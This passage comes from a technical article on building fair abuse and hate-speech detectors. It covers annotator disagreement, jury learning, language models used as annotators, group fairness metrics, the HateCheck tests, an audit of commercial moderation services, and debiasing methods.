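| 2 | 10 × 0.04 × 0.512 | 20.5% | Acceptable |
| 3 | 10 × 0.008 × 0.64 | 5.12% | Abusive |
| 4 | 5 × 0.0016 × 0.8 | 0.64% | Abusive |
| 5 | 1 × 0.00032 | 0.03% | Abusive |

The last three rows add up to a 5.8% probability of an abusive majority. Hiring more annotators makes the problem worse because a larger sample reflects the pool more closely. With 11 annotators, the probability drops to about 1.2%. If the group makes up only 13% of the pool, as Black participants did among the 641 in *Annotators with Attitudes*, five annotators reach an abusive majority 1.8% of the time.

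Real groups are less united than this, so the effect is weaker, but it can still be large. If 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else find the post abusive, five random annotators would label it abusive 32% of the time, and five members of the group would do so 94% of the time.

The table also shows how much information the vote discards. In 67% of samples, at least one of the five annotators belongs to the group and objects, but the final dataset records an objection in only 5.8%. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites research finding that this happens in practice, with aggregated labels matching the views of white annotators better than those of Black annotators, who are underrepresented in typical pools.

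Voting can also make labels inconsistent, even when each annotator is consistent. Two posts containing the same phrase may go to different groups of annotators, and most of one group may object to the phrase while most of the other does not. A detector trained on these labels then learns from contradictory examples.

### Keeping every annotator's view

The simplest alternative is to release every label instead of only the winning one. Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 of their labels. Anyone can then recompute the result with different weights, or train a model on "soft labels", the share of annotators who called each post abusive (0.4 if two of five did). Releasing every label has almost no downside, provided that the published details don't identify the annotators.

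Researchers may publish annotators' disagreements without using them. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) surveyed their annotators' ideology and moral values, and released their disagreements on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. But when they trained a model to focus on the words that justified each moral label, they treated the first annotator's choices as correct.

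Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, built a model that predicts each annotator's label separately. It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the post into a list of numbers that represents its content. All annotators share this part, so it learns from every label in the dataset.
2. Each annotator has a separate final layer, which learns from the posts that person labelled and predicts how that person would label a new one.
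3. The program counts the predicted labels and takes a majority vote only at the end.

Davani and colleagues tested it on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, about three per post. Their model reached an F1 of 59.5, against 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels, and took hardly any longer to train. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%, so the model wrongly flagged fewer acceptable posts and missed more hateful ones. That is a doubtful improvement for a platform whose reviewers check every flagged post.

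The model with a separate layer for each annotator beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotion-labelling tasks. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, too few to train their layers well. When the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it beat the ordinary model on four of the six.

This model is probably best used to predict disagreement. If p is the share of the 18 predicted annotators who call a post hateful, p × (1 − p) measures how divided they are, from 0 when they are unanimous to 0.25 when they split evenly. This score averaged 0.05 when the model's verdict was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A platform can send the divided cases to a person. However, the predicted annotators were nearly unanimous on some posts the model got wrong, and a majority vote among them can still outvote a minority.

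Giving each annotator a separate layer becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and models each cluster. Its best versions outperformed both majority-vote training and models of individual annotators, while needing less computation. Clustering by agreement also avoids asking annotators for their race or religion. But the clusters don't identify demographic groups, so nobody can tell from the output whether the annotators who object to a text belong to the group it attacks.

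### Choosing whose view decides

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who runs a forum choose whose views count. Their training data came from 17,280 American annotators, who had rated 107,620 comments for toxicity from 0 to 4 and described their own race, gender, politics and other traits. The method runs as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate any comment. It combines the text with what it has learned about the person and the person's groups, much as a film service predicts ratings.
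2. The forum's owner fills 12 seats by description, for example with six women and six men, a quarter of them Black.
3. The program draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings of a new comment and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual jury.

The owner can also set different juries for different subjects, such as one with more women for comments about women. The program can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depended on who was on the jury.

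An ordinary model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Jury learning reduced the average error to 0.61. The improvement was greatest for Black annotators, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. In the original data, the annotators of an average comment were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones, and they changed 14% of the verdicts. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

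The method makes the choice of annotators visible but doesn't ensure that it is fair. An owner who dislikes complaints about racism can fill the jury with people who share that view. Most of the moderators in the study were white, so even a diverse jury mostly reflected white people's idea of diversity. Publishing the jury's composition would at least let users object to it.

Fleisig and colleagues base the decision on the views of the group that a post attacks, rather than leaving the choice to the owner. One model identifies the targeted group. A second predicts each annotator's rating from the text and a short description of that person. The program then averages the predicted ratings of the annotators who belong to the targeted group. In the example above, it would average only the predicted ratings of the 20% who object and classify the post as abusive.

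On the same data that Gordon and colleagues used, this reduced the error in predicting the targeted group's average rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points. The first model is the least reliable part of the method. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. The posts where it missed a group were most often about race. The method also depends on having the right annotators. The data includes their race and gender but not whether they are refugees, so the method would probably find no matching annotators for the post that calls refugees parasites.

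The principle is harder to apply when a post sets two groups against each other, as many posts about Israel and Palestine do. Members of one group may read a post as a threat while members of the other read it as a plea for their lives, and the program has no basis for preferring either reading. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and also warn against tokenism. They want teams to use predicted opinions to find where they should consult real members of a group, not to replace them. This is sensible advice, because a platform that only simulates a group's objections has no members of that group to point out when the simulation is wrong.

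### How well demographics predict individuals

Both of these methods use traits such as race and gender to predict what people think. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, object that a group's average is a poor predictor of any one member's views. White annotators may on average be more likely to call AAE toxic, but many of them are not. Inferring an individual's views from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

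Researchers took 5,002 annotators from the data that Gordon and colleagues used and built a separate model layer for each, as Davani and colleagues had done. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. For women's labels, F1 was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with random groups. No difference was statistically significant for any trait.

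This contradicts the jury results less than it seems to. The model already had at least 20 labels from each person, and adding that person's age to those labels helps little. Gordon and colleagues found the same pattern. Group traits alone reduced their error only from 0.90 to 0.81, and most of the improvement to 0.61 came from information about individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues also left out race, which was the most useful demographic trait in Fleisig and colleagues' tests. They examined one trait at a time, so they couldn't detect effects specific to groups such as young Black women.

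The objection is strongest against choosing jurors by description and treating their verdict as the view of a group. It is weaker against recruiting from targeted groups, where the aim is to include people with relevant experience, who can give their own opinions rather than have them guessed. A team that wants to predict opinions may learn more by asking about attitudes. Fleisig and colleagues predicted opinions about as well from three questions, on race, social media use and whether toxic posts are a problem, as from a full set of demographic details. Those questions are also less intrusive than asking about sexual orientation.

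### Shared tasks on learning from disagreement

In a shared task, organisers publish a dataset and teams compete to build the best system for it. Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of shared tasks that has run three times since 2021. The second edition, in 2023, focused on subjective problems such as hate speech, misogyny and offensiveness, and 30 groups submitted predictions. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference and attracted 15 teams.

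The 2025 edition scored systems in two ways, both of which would also work for abuse detection. In one task, systems predicted how annotators' labels would divide. If 60% of annotators call a post ironic and a system predicts 90%, it is off by 0.3 on "ironic" and 0.3 on "not ironic", for a total error of 0.6. A system that picked only the majority label would have an error of 0.8, although an ordinary test would count it as correct. In the other task, systems predicted each named annotator's label, and the score was the share of predictions that were wrong.

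Several teams showed large language models examples of an annotator's earlier labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, report that this predicts the same person's new labels effectively, and that combining the predictions gives competitive estimates of how a whole group of annotators will divide. Another team added annotators' demographic details to a smaller model and found that nationality and ethnicity, which Orlikowski and colleagues hadn't tested, helped most. None of the 2025 datasets concerned abuse, however, and people's labels may be harder to predict for insults to their own group than for sarcasm.

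### Language models as annotators

Labeling posts with a language model spares people from reading them, but the labels still reflect somebody's views. Whether that matters again depends on what the labels are for. When the model applies a written rule, a team can check its labels against those of trained annotators who use the same guidelines. The labels are harder to check when they are used in place of people's opinions.

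In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using models to estimate opinion. They used 120 comments that at least 50 members of each group had rated as toxic or not. Models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was closer to the actual percentage than one person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five group members' ratings.

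The reason is mostly statistical. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's yes-or-no answer misses that share by 40 or 60 percentage points. The average of five women's answers is typically off by about 22 points, and that of 50 women by about 7. A model that always guessed near the middle of the range would be more accurate than one person on a comment like this. Matching five people is therefore useful to a team that can afford only five, but it is weak support for a claim to know what women think.

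Asking models to reason before answering could make their estimates worse. The models shifted from estimating how people would react to applying a standard for what counts as toxic. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the team had asked for a descriptive answer but received a prescriptive one, based on a standard that nobody had written down.

Amin and colleagues accept that people are still needed for small or very specific groups, and where those affected should take part in the decision. Their test used three broad gender groups in the United States. Models do much worse when a label depends on knowing how a community talks, as Chance and Chang found when they tested them on slurs.

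Many researchers have tried to fix this by giving the model a persona, such as "You are a Muslim and a data annotator". Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested personas with two small models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, on 1,200 posts about six groups. With short prompts like the example above, a persona from the targeted group was always more accurate than one from outside it. Insider personas generally detected more of the hateful posts, while outsider personas generally recognised more of the acceptable ones.

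"Accurate" here means that the model agreed with crowd workers' labels, so the study can't show that a Muslim persona labels posts as Muslims would. An older language model wrote the posts, which may make them easier for another model to classify than real abuse. The researchers also tried richer personas, which a model invented after looking up the topic on Wikipedia. One was a devout Catholic from a small town who worries about moral decline and wants stricter border controls. Many Catholics hold neither view, and a dataset labelled by such personas would record a model's stereotypes as if they were a group's opinions.

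Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, compared hate speech and abuse labels from models given personas with labels from the human annotators those personas described. The models used some demographic details and ignored others. Their labels tended towards the aggregate view even when the prompt asked for a personal one. A panel of personas may therefore partly restore the majority vote it was meant to replace. Models can also give too much weight to irrelevant details. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), a model's hate speech labels changed with the Myers-Briggs personality type it was given.

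Asking one model many times doesn't replace a panel of annotators either. Amin and colleagues found that averaging repeated answers from the same model helped only modestly, because the answers were nearly identical. Disagreement among people reveals that a post is contentious, but repeated runs of one model are likely to give the same answer even when it is wrong. A team that replaces annotators with a model should therefore not report agreement between the model's runs as if it were agreement between people.

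A sensible first step is to measure how much people agree, since a model can hardly be expected to match annotators better than they match one another. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) includes such a check alongside its tests of 17 models. In it, 55 people from varied cultural backgrounds labelled 100 samples about identity and explained their answers. A study of that size would cost a platform little. Where people who know the guidelines agree, a model that agrees with them can do most of the labelling. Where they disagree, and especially where members of the targeted group differ from the other annotators, the team should pay additional members of that group to label the posts and keep each of their answers.

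## Measuring and reducing unequal errors between groups

A detector can treat groups unequally even when annotators label every post correctly, because it learns which words tend to appear in abusive posts. Early Jigsaw models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced these scores to the training data.

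### How an identity term comes to signal abuse

The data consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together these figures give the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

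In the training data, a comment containing the word "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment, so a model could reduce its training errors by scoring every such comment higher. The model needs to use the surrounding words only if the data contain enough harmless uses of "gay" for this shortcut to cause many errors. The imbalance was largest among short comments, so a short, plain statement like "I am a gay man" was especially likely to score too high.

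Among other terms, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "feminist" and "atheist" were no more common.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in the scores from the unfairness it may cause, which depends on how a site uses the scores. A site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to talk about being gay. If moderators instead check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later.

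### How dialect bias passes from labels to predictions

When annotators mistake harmless African American English (AAE) for abuse, the detector learns to associate AAE spellings, grammar and vocabulary with the abusive label. This can happen without any data on who wrote the posts, and the detector may then flag AAE posts that the annotators would have accepted. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that leading detectors were 1.5 times as likely to mark posts by Black writers as offensive, and that the disparity was larger for posts in AAE.

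An ordinary test can miss this bias completely. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmless AAE posts, and annotators wrongly label 150 of them abusive. A detector that has learned the annotators' habits perfectly flags the same 150. The test counts these as correct, so the detector appears to make no false positives on AAE, even though it flags 15% of the harmless posts. A team can discover this only by having people who speak AAE relabel the test posts. The fairness measures below have the same weakness, except those that compare a detector's scores without using labels.

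### Comparing error rates

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable posts that a detector flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of abusive posts that it misses. Dixon and colleagues calculate both for each group and add up the distances from the overall rate:

FPED = sum over groups of |FPR − FPR of the group|

FNED = sum over groups of |FNR − FNR of the group|

FPED stands for false positive equality difference, and FNED for false negative equality difference. Each is zero if the detector makes that type of error at the same rate for every group.

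Suppose a detector flags 5% of acceptable posts overall, 12% of those that mention Muslims and 4% of the rest. FPED is |0.05 − 0.12| + |0.05 − 0.04| = 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.08. If the detector misses 30% of abusive posts overall, 16% of those that mention Muslims and 32% of the rest, FNED is 0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16. This pattern is typical when an identity term raises scores, because the detector wrongly flags more of the harmless posts about Muslims but also catches more of the abuse against them.

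Two groups with false positive rates of 9% and 1% would also give an FPED of 0.08, and the total doesn't show which group is worse off. The total tends to grow as a team adds groups, so totals from studies with different lists of groups aren't comparable. Both measures depend on the threshold. A team should publish each group's rates next to the totals, for the threshold it plans to use.

Researchers usually compare error rates between posts that mention different groups, because they rarely know who wrote the posts. Equal error rates for posts about Black people therefore don't show that the detector treats posts by Black people equally.

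### Comparing how posts rank

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three measures that don't depend on a threshold. They build on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abusive post scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Each measure applies this comparison to a different set of posts. "Background" posts are those that don't mention the group.

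| Measure | Abusive posts from | Acceptable posts from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | The detector can't tell abuse from acceptable posts about this group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | The background | The group | Acceptable posts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | The background | Abuse of the group scores too low, so false negatives are likely |

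Suppose a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.7 and an abusive one 0.9, while a harmless comment about another topic scores 0.1 and an abusive one 0.6. The ranking within each pair is perfect, so subgroup AUC is 1. But the harmless comment about gay people scores higher than the abusive comment about another topic, so BPSN AUC is 0. No single threshold can sort all four comments correctly, because any threshold that catches the abusive comment at 0.6 also flags the harmless one at 0.7.

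Perspective's first public version had this problem. On artificial sentences containing "gay", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.57. For "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.43, so more often than not the model rated harmless sentences with that word as more toxic than toxic sentences about other people. A team that checked only performance within each group would have missed the problem.

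AUC doesn't change when a shift in scores is too small to put posts in the wrong order. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare the scores of harmless posts about a group with those of other harmless posts. In a later version of Perspective, "black" had a BPSN AUC of 1.0, yet harmless sentences with the word outscored other harmless sentences about 82% of the time. These higher scores would matter at a low threshold but may not at a high one.

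### Swapping the identity term

Counterfactual token fairness measures how much a score changes when only the identity term in a sentence changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give the example of toxicity classifiers that called "Some people are gay" toxic but not "Some people are straight". The tester makes many such swaps and averages the differences in score. The sentences don't need labels, so biased annotators can't distort the result.

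The method assumes that a swap changes nothing else about the sentence, which often isn't true. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) swapped 85 Dutch terms that name social groups. One of its methods accepted a new sentence only if a language model rated it at least as likely as the original. This was meant to turn a demand that Moroccans go back to their country into one about Turks rather than Germans, because people in the Netherlands seldom attack Germans in this way. But this method also turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young", and it often broke Dutch grammar. Another method changed "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

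Swapping one identity term for another can change whether a sentence is hateful, even if the result is grammatical, because an insult may rely on a stereotype about one group. Swaps are most reliable for plain, harmless sentences, which should not get a high score whichever group they mention. According to *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022), researchers have mostly tested these methods on short texts or texts with only one identity term, so good results may not carry over to a long argument that mentions several groups.

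### Why the measures can conflict

A detector with the same error rates for two groups can still be right much more often about one than the other. Borkan and colleagues had crowd workers label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity. They labeled 28.38% of the comments that mentioned gay people as toxic, compared with 8.00% of all comments. The table applies a hypothetical detector with the same false positive rate (5%) and false negative rate (30%) to 10,000 comments of each kind.

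| | Comments mentioning gay people | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2,838 | 800 |
| Toxic and flagged | 1,987 | 560 |
| Harmless but flagged | 358 | 460 |
| Precision | 85% | 55% |
| Share of comments flagged | 23% | 10% |

This detector is perfectly fair by FPED and FNED, but its precision is much higher for comments about gay people, and it flags those comments more than twice as often. Lowering that precision to 55% while catching as much abuse would mean flagging about 23% of the harmless comments about gay people instead of 5%, which hardly anyone would call fairer. When the prevalence of abuse differs between groups, no detector that makes both false positives and false negatives can have equal precision and equal rates of both errors across the groups.

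Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters most for the intended use. For automatic removal, FPR is the best measure to equalise, because it is the risk a person faces of having an acceptable post removed. FNR matters more when a group's main complaint is that reports of abuse lead to no action. The share of comments flagged is a poor target on its own, since a group that attracts more abuse should have more comments about it flagged. But measured prevalence also depends on the annotators. If they wrongly label too many comments about gay people as abusive, some of the apparent difference isn't real.

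### What HateCheck can and can't show

Averages over real posts don't show which kinds of sentence a detector gets wrong. HateCheck, which Röttger, Vidgen and others published in 2021, is a set of 29 functional tests, each covering one kind of sentence. Eighteen contain hate, including threats, slurs, dehumanising statements and misspellings meant to fool a filter. The other 11 contain acceptable sentences that resemble hate, such as counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and neutral statements about a group. Many tests form contrasting pairs, like these invented ones:

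| What differs | Hateful sentence | Acceptable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the writer agrees | "Immigrants are vermin." | "Anyone who says 'immigrants are vermin' should be ashamed." |
| How the writer uses a slur | "You're nothing but a [slur]." | "We [slur]s look after each other." |
| What is negated | "Muslims are not good people." | "Muslims are not bad people." |
| The target | "I hate women." | "I hate Mondays." |

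A detector that reacts to the word "vermin" can correctly flag a hateful sentence for the wrong reason, and testing it on counterspeech that contains the same word exposes the mistake. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) summarises the original results, in which Perspective had fewer such problems than the research models but struggled with counterspeech, negation and reclaimed slurs. It sometimes over-flagged particular groups, but not systematically.

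HateCheck is more useful for finding faults than for approving a detector. A program that flagged everything would pass all 18 tests of hateful content, so a team has to read the results test by test. It also has to break them down by group, because a high overall score can hide gaps between groups.

HateCheck's test sentences are short and stand alone, which makes them much easier to classify than real posts. "We [slur]s look after each other" shows that the writer belongs to the group, but real posts often don't make that clear. Hartmann and colleagues point out that HateCheck also leaves out dialects. Because the sentences have been public since 2021, newer models may have been trained on them. Anyone who relies on the test should write some new sentences of each kind, preferably with people from the groups concerned.

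### An audit of five commercial services

Many sites buy abuse detection from a company whose model they can't inspect. Hartmann and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, by sending them more than five million queries. The posts came from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen, which is partly generated by a language model, focus on implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, jokes or hints.

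Half the posts in each dataset were abusive, so a service's accuracy should equal 100% minus the average of its false positive and false negative rates. Some of the published results, including OpenAI's on ToxiGen, don't match this formula, so the table omits them.

| Service | Civil Comments: FPR | Civil Comments: FNR | ToxiGen: FPR | ToxiGen: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
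| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | – | – |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All four services with usable results on both datasets missed far more of the implicit hate in ToxiGen than of the hate in Civil Comments. Perspective rarely flagged an acceptable ToxiGen sentence, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones. It did well on Civil Comments, perhaps partly because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset. Google's service flagged more than half the acceptable posts in Civil Comments, which would make it unusable for automatic removal at the threshold tested.

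To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues mixed posts about each group with an equal number of random posts and calculated the AUC. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service, OpenAI's service and Perspective all did worst on posts about LGBTQ people, with AUCs of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.86, and next worst on posts about Black people. Google's service did worst on posts about disability, with an AUC of 0.45, below what random scores would give. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews, although half of the 400 were acceptable.

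The researchers also swapped 34 terms for minority groups with terms for majority groups. Harmless sentences containing terms for LGBTQ people scored higher than their counterparts on every service. The gap was especially large for "gay", averaging 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than "white", and there was little bias against Asian people. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that this is because the training data contained too little abuse against these groups, which would leave them less protected.

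Two of the researchers then read samples of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain, using a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. Among the false positives, neutral mentions of a group made up 6% for Perspective and 27% for Microsoft. Descriptions of hateful events or topics that didn't endorse them made up 9% (Microsoft) to 35% (Google). Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% on each service, and reclaimed language for as much as 10% (OpenAI). Among the false negatives, implicit hate made up 19% to 28%. Other false negatives referred to a group by an unfamiliar name, or contained positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" that lowered the score.

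False positives and false negatives have much the same cause. A service that relies on identity terms will flag a woman's post about being a lesbian and miss a sentence that names no group but ranks people's worth by the melanin in their skin.

These percentages are rough. The two readers agreed only moderately well with each other (a kappa of about 0.6), and they often disagreed with the datasets' labels. They judged up to 13% of a service's false positives to be hateful, and between 7% and 12% of its false negatives to be acceptable.

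The tests ran from March to August 2024 and covered only English. OpenAI released a new moderation model that September, so the results for OpenAI in particular are out of date. Tests of language models in 2026 suggest that newer systems handle simple sentences much better but still fail on reclaimed slurs and perform unequally across groups. A company buying a moderation service today should repeat the audit on the current version. Swapping terms in a few hundred harmless sentences costs almost nothing and would probably have exposed the problem with "gay".

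### Changing the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmless examples of the words that detectors wrongly associate with abuse. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing enough for each identity term to bring the toxic share of examples containing it in line with the average for comments of similar length. They didn't need to label the passages because Wikipedia articles are rarely toxic, and 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were non-toxic. As a control, they trained another set of models with 4,620 randomly chosen additions.

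They tested the models on about 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]". With the targeted examples, FPED fell from 74.13 to 52.94 and FNED from 36.73 to 30.73, while AUC on ordinary comments barely changed. With the random examples, FPED rose slightly, to 77.72. One model's FPED can't exceed 50 with about 50 terms, so these totals presumably cover all ten models trained on each dataset. If so, the targeted examples reduced the average gap per term from about 15 percentage points to between 10 and 11. That is a worthwhile gain from adding less than 4% to the data, but most of the bias remained.

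The developers of Perspective used the same technique, and BPSN AUC for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84 on artificial sentences. On real comments, Borkan and colleagues found a clear improvement for short ones but little change overall. Most of the added examples were short, and the original bias had been worst among short comments. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve, because the developers hadn't added examples for those groups. A team that uses this technique has to know which groups need it and should collect harmless examples that resemble the posts on its own site.

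Adding examples does little to fix wrong labels. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of making a model ignore misleading words and dialect, and found them of limited use. They then used a language model to rewrite tweets in African American English (AAE) in a variety closer to standard English, and corrected labels that the rewritten versions didn't support. This weakened the link between AAE and toxicity, and they concluded that relabelling biased data works better than removing the bias from a model trained on it.

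Their automatic rewriting was only a demonstration, and a rewrite can lose the meaning of a tweet. Having AAE speakers relabel the tweets is better and not very expensive. At ten seconds a label and $15 an hour, three labels for each of 5,000 tweets would cost about $625.

### Changing how the model learns

Other remedies change what the model can use instead of changing the data. Garg and colleagues tested a method called blindness, which replaces every identity term with the same placeholder. Swapping one identity term for another then can't change the score, so the detector looks perfectly fair by that measure. But the detector also can't distinguish an attack on Muslims from the same words about a group that the policy doesn't protect, which it may need to do. They also tested a gentler method that adds a training penalty whenever a sentence and its swapped version get different scores.

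Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalise a model for relying on identity terms. During training, they estimate how much terms such as "gay" and "black" contribute to each score and penalise large contributions, which pushes the model to use the surrounding words. They reported fewer false positives on text from other sources, with no loss of accuracy on text from the original source. The method needs a list of identity terms, and if a listed word is sometimes a slur, the penalty may discourage the model from using real evidence of abuse. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) avoids the list by discouraging the model from concentrating too much on any single word.

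Adversarial training targets traits such as dialect, which no short list of words can capture. A second model, the adversary, is trained to predict from the detector's internal representation of a post whether the post is in AAE. The detector is trained to identify abuse while making the adversary's predictions fail, which should remove signs of dialect from the representation. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov reported in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) that this lowered the false positive rate for AAE with little loss of accuracy. However, the detector still trains on the wrong labels, and if dialect and label are closely linked, removing information about dialect can also remove useful information about the label.

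*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies on the same data. The table shows some of the results for BERT, a widely used language model, on comments that mention Black or white people. Gaps are sums of each group's distance from the average, in percentage points. The last column shows the average change in the model's confidence in its prediction when the researchers swapped the group mentioned. Lower is better in every column except accuracy.

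| Remedy | Accuracy | Gap in FPR | Gap in FNR | Change after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.2 |
| Balancing each group's toxic and harmless examples | 78.0% | 2.4 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Adding swapped copies of sentences | 76.8% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 0.5 |
| Discouraging attention to single words | 79.2% | 1.0 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Causal debiasing, another change to training | 78.8% | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.8 |

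Adding swapped copies to the training data almost eliminated the effect of a swap, as intended, but made the gap in false positives much wider and nearly doubled the gap in false negatives. For religion, the same remedy improved all three fairness measures. No remedy in the study improved every measure for race, gender and religion alike.

Prompted language models gave similarly mixed results. When the researchers told Qwen3-4B, a small model, to be fair, the gap in false positives between religions fell from 21.1 points to 4.7, and accuracy on those comments rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. But the gap in accuracy between religions grew from 17.4 points to 19.3. Adding an instruction takes so little effort that it is always worth testing, but a team has to test it on each group and each measure it cares about.

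The remedy for unequal errors should fit their cause. A team can add harmless examples of an identity term that appears too often in abuse, or relabel text in a dialect that annotators misread. Penalties for unequal errors and adversarial training are most useful when the team can't get better data. Whichever remedy it chooses, the team shouldn't judge the result by the measure that the remedy directly optimises.

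### Whether explanations help find bias

An explanation tool assigns each word in a post a number showing how much it contributed to the detector's score. If "Muslim" contributes most of the score of a harmless post, a reviewer has good reason to distrust the verdict. Wang and colleagues tested 16 versions of these tools on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how heavily each prediction relied on identity terms, then compared this with how much the prediction changed when they swapped those terms.

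The best tools were good at identifying the predictions that changed most, even in models that had already received a remedy. One of these tools, occlusion, hides a word and records how the score changes. Asking a language model to explain its own output was less reliable.

This result is not very surprising, because hiding an identity term and swapping it are similar experiments. A team that can make sensible swaps may as well use them instead of explanations. Explanations are more useful for long or unusual posts where a swap would make no sense. Wang and colleagues left out posts with slurs aimed at a group, so their study doesn't show whether explanations can separate reclaimed slurs from hostile ones.

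Explanations did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. Some models may rely little on identity terms but heavily on words associated with them, as when the commercial services reacted to "Israeli" in harmless posts. Earlier research has shown that developers can train a model to hide its reliance on sensitive words, so a supplier's explanations can't replace an outside test. Penalties based on explanations did help reduce bias during training, which supports Kennedy and colleagues' approach.

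### How often researchers check

*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review of 56 hate speech detection studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though those published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. Only 17 of the 56 fully addressed implicit hate. Some researchers may have run checks that they didn't report, but a company choosing among published detectors will often have no group results to compare.

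Measuring error rates for each group also requires enough posts about that group. Hartmann and colleagues had only 130 Civil Comments posts about Latino people, half of them acceptable. With 65 acceptable posts, one extra mistake raises the false positive rate by 1.5 percentage points, and an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 1,000 acceptable posts per group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 12% from one of 4%. Acceptable posts are easier to collect than abusive ones because most posts about any group are harmless.

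## Estimating how a detector will perform on real traffic

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of abuse than a real site does, so a detector's precision can fall sharply on real traffic even if its error rates stay the same.

### From a test score to real posts

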